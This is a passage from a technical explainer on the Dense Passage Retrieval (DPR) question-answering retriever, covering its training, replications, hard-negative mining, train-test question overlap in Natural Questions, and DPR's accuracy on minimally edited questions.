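| Inner product | Negative log-likelihood | 44.9 | 66.8 | 78.1 |
| Inner product | Triplet | 41.6 | 65.0 | 77.2 |
| Distance | Negative log-likelihood | 43.5 | 64.7 | 76.1 |
| Distance | Triplet | 42.2 | 66.0 | 78.1 |

The top-20 results are within 2 points of one another. The standard combination has a clearer advantage in how often the first passage retrieved contains an answer, but Karpukhin and colleagues had tuned the training settings for that combination and reused them for the others.

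DPR's developers also tried training the question encoder together with the reader, so that errors in the final answer would influence retrieval. They kept the passage encoder fixed to avoid having to embed Wikipedia again. Exact match on the development questions was 39.8%, the same as when they trained the two parts separately.

The final version of DPR is trained in batches of 128 questions for up to 40 epochs, or passes through the training questions, which takes about 18,400 updates. The smaller data sets get up to 100 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises to 10⁻⁵ during a short warm-up and then declines. The optimiser is Adam, which adapts the size of the update for each weight. To limit overfitting, training uses a dropout rate of 0.1, randomly switching off a tenth of the network's internal values at each step.

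The documentation for *Dense Passage Retrieval*, the code that Karpukhin and colleagues released, gives a training time of about a day on eight GPUs. It recommends choosing the best saved version of the model by average rank instead of loss. A low loss on a few hundred passages doesn't guarantee a good ranking among the 21 million that DPR searches. From epoch 30, the program therefore ranks each development question's positive passage within a large pool and averages the ranks. The developers found that this average predicted final retrieval accuracy better than the loss did.

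### Replications

Ma and colleagues confirmed DPR's scores using the released models, but did not test whether someone else could train equally good ones. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) retrained DPR separately on all five data sets with similar settings, using *Tevatron*, a software toolkit for dense retrieval. Top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions was 79.8%, compared with 78.4% in the original paper. It was also higher on TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, but slightly lower on SQuAD (62.3%, down from 63.2%).

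The programmer karlstratos wrote *minDPR*, a compact reimplementation of DPR. Two runs that differed only in their random starting conditions scored 79.5% and 79.7% on Natural Questions. Training with the official code gave 79.1%, and the released model scored 80.1%. DPR's accuracy is therefore reproducible, and the published figure is a little low. Given this spread, a difference of a few tenths of a point, such as the gain from a batch of 512, could be due to chance. Top-1 accuracy varied more between the same two runs, at 46.3% and 45.5%.

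### Later methods for choosing negatives

The negatives chosen with BM25 are passages that would mislead a keyword search, and they may not be the ones that mislead DPR. Most later work on training dense retrievers has tried to find better negatives.

Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* that in-batch negatives are the main obstacle. A negative with almost no loss has almost no gradient, as with the Irish Sea passage above, and a random batch seldom contains anything harder. If 100 of Wikipedia's 21 million passages are difficult to tell from the right one, only about one in 1,600 random batches of 128 passages would include any of them.

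ANCE trains the retriever on its own mistakes. While some GPUs train the encoder, others use a recent copy of it to re-embed the whole collection and rebuild the index every 10,000 batches. Each question's negative comes from the 200 passages that this index ranks highest for the question, excluding those known to be relevant. Starting from the released DPR model, ANCE reached a top-20 accuracy of 81.9% on Natural Questions.

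DPR's developers adopted a simpler version of this idea in March 2021. They searched once with the existing model, used its errors as hard negatives, and trained a new model from scratch on both the old and new examples. Top-1 accuracy rose from 45.9% to 52.5%, and top-20 accuracy from 80.0% to 81.3%. As with the BM25 negatives, the largest gain was at the top of the ranking.

Mining negatives this way can teach the retriever to avoid right answers, because a highly ranked passage that no annotator marked may still answer the question. Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, checked such passages for 100 questions from MS MARCO, a set of Bing search queries, and found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant. RocketQA therefore uses a cross-encoder to score each candidate and keeps as negatives only those that the cross-encoder confidently rejects.

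Qu and colleagues measured how each step affected top-5 accuracy on Natural Questions. Sharing negatives across GPUs as well as within a batch raised it from 68.5% to 68.9%. Adding hard negatives lowered it to 68.0% without the filter but raised it to 73.2% with the filter. Training on more questions that the cross-encoder had labelled raised it to 74.0%.

The complete RocketQA method reached a top-20 accuracy of 82.7%, but not all of its lead over DPR comes from better negatives. RocketQA starts from ERNIE 2.0, a language model with BERT's architecture but different pretraining. After the first training step, before hard negatives were added, top-100 accuracy was 87.6% with ERNIE and 86.0% with BERT. That 1.6-point difference is about half of the complete method's 3.1-point lead over DPR in top-100 accuracy.

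### Questions with passages, never questions with questions

Better negatives change which incorrect passages the model learns to rank below the correct one for a question. *PAIR* (2021) also adds a loss that compares passages with one another, but none of these methods compares two questions.

Each score in DPR's loss is the inner product of a question embedding and a passage embedding, and the gradient for a question's embedding combines only passage embeddings. The matrix for the batch of three above has a score for the lyrics question and Smith's passage, but none for the lyrics question and the music question. The two questions can influence each other only through the passages and encoder weights they share.

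The loss therefore doesn't directly require similar embeddings for two wordings of the same question, or different embeddings for two questions with different answers. The latter two can end up with nearly identical embeddings if the passage for one rarely appears as a negative for the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute DPR's errors on minimally edited questions to this missing signal, and propose adding a second loss that compares questions directly.

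## How much of DPR's test score comes from repeated questions

DPR's test score depends partly on how closely the test questions resemble the training questions, even though its training never compares one question with another. People often type the same question into a search engine in slightly different words. Natural Questions has no exact duplicates, but its random split can put one wording of a question in the training set and another in the test set.

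### Counting the repeats

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measured this overlap in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Shared answers are easy to find automatically. For 63.6% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a reference answer also appears as an answer in the training set. These questions aren't necessarily repeats, since an answer such as "8" fits many questions.

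To find repeated questions, Lewis and colleagues drew 1,000 test questions at random from each data set and, for each one, listed up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer. Three expert annotators then searched these lists for paraphrases of the test question that had the same answer. When two annotators judged the same 100 questions, they agreed on 93.

In Natural Questions, 32.5% of the sampled test questions had at least one such paraphrase in the training set, and those that did had 2.8 on average. The share was 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions.

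Of 100 pairs of repeated questions that Lewis and colleagues inspected, 81 differed by only one or two words. For example, the test set has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie". Matching another 14 pairs required some skill at recognising paraphrases, and matching the other 5 required a deeper understanding of the language.

### Scores on repeated and new questions

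Lewis and colleagues then compared how several systems did on repeated questions, on new questions whose answer appears in the training set, and on questions whose answer does not. The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions in percent.

| System | All | Repeated question | Shared answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR retriever and reader | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
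| Fusion-in-Decoder (DPR retriever, larger reader) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| BART (no retrieval) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Nearest training question, DPR embeddings | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Nearest training question, keywords | 22.2 | 56.8 | 4.1 | 0.0 |

Repeated questions make up 32.5% of the sample. If they make up the same share of the whole test set, they account for about 22.6 (0.325 × 69.4) of the DPR system's 41.3 points, or about 55% of its correct answers.

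Repeated questions don't require a retriever. Lewis and colleagues trained BART, a language model, to answer questions without any passages. It scores within two points of DPR on repeated questions but answers almost no questions correctly when the answer is new.

Fusion-in-Decoder uses DPR to find passages but has a larger reader that combines 100 of them and writes its own answer. Its exact match score is 15 points higher than the original system's on questions with no overlap, but only 2 points higher on repeated ones. DPR's original reader therefore caused many of the errors on new questions. A better reader narrows the gap between repeated and new questions but doesn't close it. The gap also remains in a later system that revises the question's embedding during the search. *Optimizing Test-Time Query Representations for Dense Retrieval* (2022) reports that this system scored 70.1% on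 repeated questions and 33.7% on those with no overlap.

### Answering from the nearest training question

The fourth row of the table comes from a system that never consults Wikipedia. It embeds the test question *q* with DPR's question encoder and finds the training question with the highest inner product:

$$q^*=\underset{q'\in\text{training set}}{\arg\max}\;E_Q(q)^{\top}E_Q(q')$$

It then returns the stored answer to *q\**. If the training question nearest to the test question about *A Goofy Movie* is the one quoted above, the system correctly returns "Jason Marsden".

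On repeated questions, this method scores 69.4%, the same as the full DPR system. It does better than the full system on repeated questions in TriviaQA (81.5% against 80.4%) and WebQuestions (78.8% against 74.1%). The method can only return answers from the training set, so it must score zero on questions with no overlap.

The result shows that DPR's question encoder usually places a reworded question near the original, probably because both wordings have to match the same passages. DPR stores no training questions and has to find a passage that contains the answer, so the result doesn't show that DPR itself answers by looking up old questions.

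*PAQ* (2021) applied the same idea to a much larger store of 65 million questions and answers generated from Wikipedia. Its system, RePAQ, retrieves the most similar stored questions and uses a second model to choose among the top 50. It scored 73.5% on repeated questions, 39.7% on questions where only the answer was repeated and 26.0% on questions with no overlap, beating the original DPR system on all three. When RePAQ answered correctly, the question it retrieved was a paraphrase of the test question 89% of the time.

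Retrieving a similar question is risky when a small difference between the questions changes the answer. For "what is the meaning of the name didymus", the first question RePAQ retrieved was about which language the name comes from, and its stored answer was "Greek". The correct answer, "twin", was stored with the fifth question.

### Retriever errors and reader errors

Exact match doesn't show whether an error comes from the retriever or the reader. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2020) reports top-100 accuracy for the same three groups of questions. The last row of the table below is the DPR system's exact match divided by DPR's top-100 accuracy, which estimates how often the system answers correctly when at least one of the first 100 passages contains the answer.

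| Natural Questions, percent | Repeated question | Shared answer only | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, top-100 accuracy | 93.2 | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| BM25, top-100 accuracy | 81.2 | 85.1 | 70.6 |
| DPR system, exact match | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| Exact match ÷ DPR's top-100 accuracy | 74 | 39 | 25 |

Retrieval accuracy is 16 points lower on questions with no training overlap than on repeated questions, and exact match is 50 points lower. Most of the additional errors on new questions therefore occur after the retriever has found a passage containing the answer. Some of those passages may contain the answer only by chance, so the reader may cause somewhat fewer of these errors than the figures suggest.

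DPR's training also doesn't account for all of the drop in retrieval accuracy. BM25 doesn't learn from the training questions, yet its accuracy falls by 11 points, so questions with no overlap must be harder in themselves. DPR's lead over BM25 is 12 points on repeated questions and 6 on those with no overlap. *Generation-Augmented Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* attributes the large gap on repeated questions to BM25's inability to match paraphrases. But BM25 has to match a question's wording to a passage in all three groups, so DPR's training on nearly identical questions seems to better explain why the gap is largest on repeated questions.

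DPR also retrieves well for questions it couldn't have memorised. *Learning to Retrieve Passages without Supervision* (2021) gives top-20 accuracy for the 1,313 test questions whose answers don't appear in the training set. DPR reached 68.7% and BM25 55.5%, compared with 80.1% and 62.9% on the full test set. DPR still leads by 13 percentage points on these questions, down from 17 on the full set.

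All of these comparisons use different test questions for each group, so differences in difficulty affect the results. Zhan, Xie and colleagues avoided this in *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (2022) by keeping the test questions fixed and changing the training set. They used MS MARCO, the set of Bing queries, with 97 test queries from the TREC retrieval competitions of 2019 and 2020. Overlap is common there too, as 51% of the 2019 queries asked for the same thing as a training query.

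Zhan and colleagues trained a dense retriever similar to DPR on 45,000 queries that closely resembled the test queries, and another on 45,000 from which they had excluded the closest matches. They measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. The retriever scored 0.647 with similar training queries and 0.558 without them, a fall of 14%. BM25, which used the training queries only to tune its settings, scored about 0.49 in both cases. Similar training questions therefore improve dense retrieval itself, although the retriever still beat BM25 without them.

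### New combinations and new entities

Liu, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering*, looked at what makes new questions difficult. They used software to split each question into its question word, its verb, any entities with Wikipedia pages, and the remaining phrases. "Who is the owner of Reading Football Club?" becomes "who", "is", "Reading Football Club" and "owner". They then sorted the test questions into three categories:

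- *Overlap*: a single training question contains all the parts.
- *Recombination*: every part occurs in the training set, but no single training question contains them all.
- *New entity*: at least one entity occurs in no training question.

Four annotators checked the results and kept 2,539 of the 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions. They counted only superficial paraphrases as overlap, which helps explain why overlapping questions make up 23% of the test set, compared with the 32.5% that Lewis and colleagues found. For each kind of question, the table gives DPR's scores in percent and an example, with a training question that the annotators saw beside it.

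| Category | Test question | Training question | Top-20 | Top-100 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | who got the first nobel prize in physics | the same, with "won" instead of "got" | 89.5 | 92.0 | 71.3 |
| Recombination | what is the most popular religion in Sweden | the same question about Ukraine | 74.7 | 82.4 | 25.9 |
| New entity | who wrote the song the glory of love | a question about the singer of "guilty of love in the first degree" | 75.4 | 83.1 | 33.8 |

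DPR's retrieval accuracy is almost the same for recombinations and new entities, and about 15 points higher for overlap questions. Exact match is 8 points lower for recombinations than for new entities, so by this measure the reader does worse on unfamiliar combinations. These results are for Natural Questions, which contains a broad mix of questions, but DPR does much worse on EntityQuestions, a data set of simple questions about particular entities.

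Top-k accuracy sometimes hides a retrieval error. One question asked who played Mary in *Christmas with the Kranks*. The correct answer is Felicity Huffman, and one retrieved passage said she appeared in the film. But no retrieved passage mentioned both Mary and the film, so the reader had no evidence for choosing Huffman and picked another cast member, Julie Gonzalo. Top-k accuracy still counts this retrieval as successful.

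Liu and colleagues also tested how well the Fusion-in-Decoder reader does without competing passages on the same topic. They gave it one passage containing the answer and filled the remaining places with random passages. Exact match rose from 40.0% to 46.1% on recombinations and from 47.7% to 54.0% on new entities, but fell from 78.9% to 74.3% on overlap questions. Recombinations still trailed overlap questions by 28 points. When all the passages were random, the system answered only 5.1% of overlap questions correctly, so unlike BART, it relied on the retriever rather than memory to answer repeated questions.

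Liu and colleagues also found that the reader, Fusion-in-Decoder, was more accurate on question patterns that occurred more often in training. They identified patterns such as "who plays [entity] in [entity]" by replacing the entities in each question with a placeholder, and they considered only questions for which the retriever had found a passage with the answer. The frequency of patterns doesn't explain the reader's high score on overlap questions, because common and rare patterns occur in similar proportions in all three categories.

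Entities that occur often in the training questions had the opposite effect on recombinations. For "How many farmers are there in the USA", nearly all the retrieved passages were highly relevant. According to one, there were 3.2 million farmers, and according to another, there were 2.2 million farms. The system answered "2.2 million". The retriever had found the right passage, but the reader took its answer from the similar statement about farms.

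### Why the standard test can hide errors on small changes

When a test question is a light rewording of a training question, a retriever can return the passages it learned for the original without detecting which words changed. Ignoring small differences in wording probably helps on the standard test, because most close matches between test and training questions seem to have the same answer.

This is an inference that neither overlap study tests directly. Lewis and colleagues showed their annotators only training questions with similar answers, so they couldn't count near-identical questions with different answers. Such pairs do exist, as the questions about Sweden and Ukraine show, but others are less clear-cut. Liu and colleagues found that the training and test sets both contain a question about where Dolly Parton grew up. The answer is "Tennessee" in one set and "Sevierville", a town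 in Tennessee, in the other, so the same passage could answer both questions.

About a third of the test questions in Natural Questions are nearly identical to, or paraphrases of, a training question with the same answer. A retriever can do well on these without recognizing small differences in wording, such as "music" instead of "lyrics". When Zhang and colleagues tested DPR on training questions with edits that changed the answer, exact match was between 20% and 25%, compared with 43% on the standard test.

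## What happens when a training question is changed by a word or two

Zhang and colleagues tested DPR on training questions from Natural Questions after changing one to three words in each so that the answer changed too. They call these minimally edited questions, or MEQs. One training question, about the film *Pet Sematary 2*, has the answer "Coweta County, Georgia". Deleting the "2" changes the answer to "Maine". DPR gave the two questions such similar embeddings that it returned the sequel's passage for both.

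### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed this kind of test for language processing in general. They were concerned that a test set usually comes from the same source as the training set and so has the same gaps. In one collection of sentence pairs, for instance, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs where the first sentence implies the second. A model can learn that "cat" rules out implication and lose almost no accuracy on the test.

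Nobody can fill all such gaps, so Gardner and colleagues check small neighbourhoods instead. An expert takes a test item and makes small changes that alter the correct output. Formally, a contrast set *C*(*x*) for an item *x* is any sample of inputs *x′*, with their correct outputs *y′*, that lie within a small distance ε of *x*. A model has contrast consistency on the set if its prediction *ŷ* is right for every member:

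$$\hat{y}(x')=y'\quad\text{for all }(x',y')\in C(x)$$

Consistency is stricter than average accuracy. If each set contains an original item and one changed version, a model that always gives the same answer to both can get half the items right, but its consistency is zero.

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten existing data sets and tested a strong model on each. On DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, the model's score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the changed items, and it got everything right in only 39.0% of the sets. The second-lowest share of sets answered entirely correctly, 17.3%, came from a program that analyses grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program almost always made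 the same choice whatever followed "with". DPR would make a similar mistake if it returned the same passages whether a question contained "music" or "lyrics".

The models may have scored lower on the changed items because those items are harder. To check, the researchers tested themselves on four of the data sets, using items that someone else had written. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the changed items, while the models scored 4.6 to 15.2 points lower on the same data sets. The changes therefore made the items slightly harder for people, but not enough to explain the models' errors.

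### Edited questions need true answers

Contrast sets are relatively easy to make for reading tests, where the answer depends only on the passage supplied. Replacing "Hawaii" with "New York" in a passage about Barack Obama's birthplace changes the correct answer, and it doesn't matter that the new passage is false. In open-domain question answering, the edited question must have a true answer that the collection contains. Many small edits fail this requirement. "Where did the Titanic make its second voyage to?" differs from a good question by one word but has no answer, because the ship sank on its first voyage.

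Zhang and colleagues thought finding edits that work would be too difficult for crowd workers, because each attempt might require long searches. They took candidates from two other sources instead.

The larger was InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model. Its prompt contained the instruction "Generate a similar question that has a different answer", several handwritten examples, and a training question with its answer. The model completed the prompt with a new question and answer. Zhang and colleagues sampled ten completions for each training question.

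The other source was a data set that *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) introduced to study ambiguous questions. Crowd workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Natural Questions. When a question had several answers, they wrote a minimally edited version of the question for each answer. For example, "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" became a question about Clay Matthews Jr., with the answer 69.5, and another about Clay Matthews III, with the answer 91.5. More than half of the development and test questions had more than one answer.

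For AmbigQA, Min and colleagues had two workers annotate each development and test question, and a third reviewed the results unless the two agreed exactly. Only one worker annotated each training question, and no one reviewed the result. Zhang and colleagues edited only training questions, so their AmbigQA candidates come from the unreviewed data. Some of the reference answers may be incomplete or wrong, which would lower any retriever's score.

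### Filtering and checking the candidates

A candidate had to meet five conditions to enter the test:

- It kept the original's question word, such as "who" or "how". Its only new word could not be "first", "last", "new", "next", "original" or "not", because InstructGPT often added these and usually produced unanswerable questions.
- It differed from the original by one, two or three words, counting insertions, deletions and replacements.
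- Its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the original's. The embeddings came from Contriever, a dense retriever whose training uses no labelled questions. Random pairs from Natural Questions average about 0.30.
- A separate language model, trained to recognise paraphrases, did not classify the two questions as paraphrases.
- Its answer was different.

When several InstructGPT candidates for the same training question passed the automatic filters, Zhang and colleagues kept the one that appeared most often among the ten completions.

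Zhang and colleagues then checked the InstructGPT answers. They accepted an answer if Google displayed a highlighted answer that matched it. Otherwise, an annotator judged whether the new question was a good variation and searched for its answer. A second annotator did the same unless the first annotator's answer exactly matched InstructGPT's. They discarded the question if the annotators disagreed or either one rejected it. Every remaining answer had support from two sources, although one was often InstructGPT. For AmbigQA, volunteers checked only that the old and new answers weren't two names for the same thing.

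This left 2,293 questions from InstructGPT (the GPT set) and 1,050 from AmbigQA (the AmbigQA set). The GPT set has at most one edit per training question, so it covers just under 3% of the training questions.

The procedure departs from several of Gardner and colleagues' recommendations. They want the creators of a data set to write its contrast sets by hand, and they advise against using a model to select the items because this can tailor the test to that model's weaknesses. The Contriever filter carries some of this risk, since it keeps only pairs of questions that Contriever, another dense retriever, embeds almost identically, and DPR may well confuse the same pairs. The paraphrase filter has the opposite effect because it keeps only changes that another neural model could detect. The results are best read as DPR's error rate on selected difficult edits, which could be higher than its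 error rate on all small edits that change an answer.

### What the edits change

Zhang and colleagues sorted the edits in the GPT set by type. The examples include several pairs from earlier sections.

| Edited word | Share | Original question and edit | Change of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 28.0% | Who wrote the music (→ lyrics) for the national anthem? | John Stafford Smith → Francis Scott Key |
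| Verb | 18.5% | When did Australia stop (→ start) using one cent coins? | 1992 → 1966 |
| Adjective | 18.2% | How many (+ inhabited) islands are in Andaman and Nicobar? | 572 → 37 |
| Number | 14.2% | Where did season 2 (→ 3) of Jersey Shore take place? | Miami Beach → Seaside Heights |
| Ordinal | 9.2% | (+ Second) highest scoring NBA players of all time in one game? | Wilt Chamberlain → Kobe Bryant |
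| Date | 6.6% | Who ruled the Holy Roman Empire in 1509 (→ 1519)? | Maximilian I → Charles V |
| Preposition or conjunction | 2.9% | Where did the Titanic make its maiden voyage from (→ to)? | Southampton → New York |
| Other | 2.4% | | |

The edits replace a word with its opposite 22.5% of the time, as with "stop" and "start". This is most common in edits to verbs, where the share is 41%.

The GPT questions differ from their originals by 1.18 words on average and the AmbigQA questions by 2.39. Most of the AmbigQA edits add a condition that makes an ambiguous question specific. Zhang and colleagues regard the GPT set as the more natural sample of small edits. It is also the better test of whether DPR can recognise a change in meaning, because an original AmbigQA question could already have had the new answer under one of its readings.

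### Ranking 50 passages

The first test didn't require a search of Wikipedia. For each question, Zhang and colleagues assembled 50 passages: one that answers the question, 30 that BM25 ranks highly but that don't contain the answer, and 19 random ones. DPR then ranked them. One measure is the average rank of the correct passage. Another is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank *r* over all *N* questions:

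$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give an MRR of (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58. The measure mainly reflects how often the correct passage ranks first or near the top.

This test needs a known correct passage for each question, which Zhang and colleagues had for 1,229 of the GPT questions and 625 of the AmbigQA questions. For the GPT set, annotators judged whether any of the three highest-ranked BM25 passages containing the answer also answered the question. For the AmbigQA set, the researchers used the first passage in the supplied documents that contained the answer, so some of these passages may contain it only by chance.

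| Questions | Average rank | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 2.36 | 0.784 |
| AmbigQA set | 5.09 | 0.563 |
| GPT set | 5.44 | 0.507 |

The correct passage typically stays near the top of the 50 but comes first much less often. Zhang and colleagues also report that MRR was 39% lower on the AmbigQA set than on the training questions, and 45% lower on the GPT set. These percentages imply an MRR of about 0.92 on the training questions, so DPR had learned those questions very well.

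The 30 BM25 passages probably include many that answer the original question, since the two questions share nearly all their words. Including the BM25 passages directly tests whether DPR can rank passages on the same topic. It also makes a comparison with BM25 unfair, because the wrong passages among them are the ones BM25 ranks highest.

### Searching Wikipedia

The second test used the full collection of 21 million passages and all 3,343 edited questions. The table gives top-k accuracy in percent for DPR and BM25.

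| Retriever | Questions | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | Standard test | 46.6 | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| DPR | AmbigQA set | 28.5 | 50.0 | 65.6 |
| DPR | GPT set | 31.5 | 57.3 | 73.2 |
| BM25 | Standard test | 23.2 | 45.3 | 64.5 |
| BM25 | AmbigQA set | 16.8 | 34.2 | 48.8 |
| BM25 | GPT set | 21.1 | 42.7 | 61.7 |

DPR does much worse on both edited sets than on the standard test. Its top-1 accuracy is 18 points lower on the AmbigQA set and 15 points lower on the GPT set, and these drops are far too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. But DPR still beats BM25 on both sets in all three columns, and its top-1 accuracy on the GPT set is higher than BM25's on the standard test. Switching to keyword search would therefore make retrieval worse on these questions, even though BM25 is sensitive to individual words.

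DPR's scores on the edited sets may be slightly too high, because Zhang and colleagues chose the saved version of the model that ranked passages best on those same edited questions. For the standard test, they chose the version that did best on separate development questions, but they had no such questions for the edited sets.

DPR was less accurate when Zhang and colleagues trained it with BERT-large instead of the smaller BERT-base. Its top-1 accuracy was 26.8% on the AmbigQA set and 29.2% on the GPT set, about 2 points lower on each, and its top-20 accuracy was lower too. Other retrievers may have trouble with different questions. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) places DPR among the three worst performers in its comparison, and the queries on which these three do worst overlap little with the hardest queries for most other models.

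### Harder questions or an insensitive retriever

Some of DPR's drop could occur because the edited questions are harder to answer from Wikipedia with any retriever. If so, BM25 should do worse on them too. Because BM25 doesn't learn from the training questions, its drop gives an estimate of this effect. The table shows how many percentage points each retriever loses compared with the standard test.

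| | DPR, AmbigQA set | BM25, AmbigQA set | DPR, GPT set | BM25, GPT set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 18.1 | 6.4 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| Top-5 | 20.0 | 11.1 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| Top-20 | 15.6 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

On the GPT set, BM25 loses only 2 to 3 points, little more than chance could produce, so answers to these questions seem about as easy to find as answers to ordinary ones. DPR loses 15 points at top 1, so most of that drop must come from something specific to DPR.

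On the AmbigQA set, by contrast, the two retrievers lose almost exactly the same number of points at top 20, which suggests that the loss comes mainly from the questions or their reference answers. But the share of questions with no answer in the first 20 passages rises by a factor of 1.8 for DPR, from 18.8% to 34.4%, and by a factor of only 1.4 for BM25. At top 1, DPR has both the larger drop in points and the larger proportional rise in misses.

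One reason both retrievers do worse may be that the AmbigQA and GPT questions have fewer reference answers. They average 1.47 and 1.18 respectively, compared with 1.79 for standard test questions. With fewer accepted answers, a passage is less likely to contain one.

The standard test also inflates DPR's lead over BM25. About a third of its questions repeat a training question with the same answer, and DPR's lead is about twice as large on those as on questions with no overlap. An edited question has a different answer from its original, so DPR loses this advantage. Part of its drop on edited questions would therefore appear on any set of new questions. Liu and colleagues tested six systems on Natural Questions, and even the best result was 13.1% lower for new combinations of familiar parts than for the full test set, and 5.4% lower for questions with new entities.

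The strongest evidence that DPR is insensitive to small edits is its drop in top-1 accuracy on the GPT set, where BM25's accuracy hardly falls. It is unclear how much of DPR's drop would occur on any new question, so the size of the effect is uncertain. DPR usually finds the right topic and often has the right passage in its top 20, but it has trouble ranking that passage first, as in the invented example of the anthem questions.

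### The same passages for both questions

Zhang and colleagues also compared the passages DPR returned for each edited question with those it returned for the original. About 70% of the top five were the same. The researchers take this as a sign that DPR has difficulty telling the questions apart, which they attribute to training that never compares one question with another.

A retriever can be right to return the same passage for both questions, because one passage may answer both. Min and colleagues give the example of when the first Harry Potter film came out. One Wikipedia passage contains both the date of its premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square, 4 November 2001, and the date it reached cinemas, 16 November. A good retriever should return this passage for questions about either date. A passage on the Titanic's maiden voyage could also easily name both Southampton and New York.

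Such passages appear to be common. On the GPT set, DPR finds the new answer in its first five passages for 57.3% of the questions, even though it returns most of those passages for the original question too. Some of the new answers must come from the one or two passages that differ, but many are probably in the shared passages.

The same average could also come from pairs of questions that each share three or four passages, or from a mixture of pairs that share all five and pairs that share none. The measurement covers only questions with different answers, so it doesn't show how much higher the overlap would be for two wordings of the same question. If a retriever distinguishes meanings well, the overlap should be clearly higher for rewordings than for questions with different answers.

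Overlap is a problem when the shared passages contain only the original answer, as in the *Pet Sematary* example. It helps explain why DPR fails on such questions but does not reliably measure how often it fails. When Zhang and colleagues later retrained DPR, the version with the least overlap did not retrieve best.

### The reader's share of the errors

Zhang and colleagues introduce the problem with figures for the whole system, in which a Fusion-in-Decoder reader answers questions from DPR's first five passages. Exact match was about 63% on the training questions, 43.2% on the standard test, 25.8% on the GPT set and 19.7% on the AmbigQA set.

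The 63% is a poor baseline because the retriever and the reader had both trained on those questions. But even relative to the standard test, exact match is 40% lower on the GPT set and 54% lower on the AmbigQA set. The relative drops in top-5 accuracy are much smaller, at 18% and 29%, so something must also go wrong after retrieval. As before, the table's estimate of the reader's success rate is exact match divided by top-k accuracy, here for five passages.

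| Percent | Standard test | AmbigQA set | GPT set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR, top-5 accuracy | 70.0 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| Exact match with DPR's passages | 43.2 | 19.7 | 25.8 |
| Exact match ÷ DPR's top-5 accuracy | 62 | 39 | 45 |
| BM25, top-5 accuracy | 45.3 | 34.2 | 42.7 |
| Exact match with BM25's passages | 28.4 | 15.2 | 20.5 |
| Exact match ÷ BM25's top-5 accuracy | 63 | 44 | 48 |

If the reader had kept its 62% success rate, exact match would have been about 35% on the GPT set and 31% on the AmbigQA set. By this estimate, worse retrieval accounts for about 8 of the 17 points lost on the GPT set and 12 of the 23 or 24 lost on the AmbigQA set. The other points are lost after the reader has received a passage with the answer. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore suggest that worse retrieval causes only about half of the additional errors, although they call retrieval the bottleneck for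 these questions.

The reader's success rate falls similarly with BM25's passages, from 63% to 48% and 44%. The reader itself evidently does worse on edited questions, whichever retriever supplies the passages. It was trained on the same original questions as DPR and may be giving the answers it learned for them. Exact match is also stricter on the edited sets because they have fewer reference answers.

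DPR may still be responsible for some of the errors that this calculation assigns to the reader. When the reader receives only the first passage, exact match on the standard test is about 70% of top-1 accuracy for both retrievers. This ratio falls to 56% for DPR and 63% for BM25 on the GPT set, and to 49% for DPR and 65% for BM25 on the AmbigQA set. So when the first passage contains the new answer, the reader is less likely to give that answer if the passage came from DPR than if it came from BM25. DPR's passage may be mainly about the original question and mention the new answer only in passing, in which case top-1 accuracy overstates how well DPR handles the edits. Or BM25 may succeed on different, easier questions.

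Giving the reader more passages recovers few of the lost answers. Going from 5 to 20 passages raises DPR's top-k accuracy by about 16 points on each edited set, but exact match rises by only 3.5 points on the GPT set and 2.2 on the AmbigQA set. On the standard test, top-k accuracy rises less, by 11 points, but exact match rises by 5.9. Correct passages further down the list are less useful for edited questions, perhaps because several passages above them support the answer to the original question.

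All these scores are averages over the edited questions alone. Contrast consistency, as Gardner and colleagues define it, also requires the system to answer the original question correctly. With five passages, it is therefore at most 25.8% on the GPT set and 19.7% on the AmbigQA set, and lower if the system gets some edited questions right but their originals wrong.

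## What happens when a familiar question names an unfamiliar entity

Replacing the name in a question is another small edit that changes the answer, and DPR handles it badly when the new name is rare. For the question "Where was Arve Furset born?", about a Norwegian composer and jazz musician from Askvoll, DPR's top three passages were about the Norse legendary figure Gard Agdi, a legendary woman called Yrsa, and a sailor known as Arvid Noe. DPR usually finds the right topic for a minimally edited question but ranks the passages on it badly, whereas here it missed the topic altogether.

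### EntityQuestions

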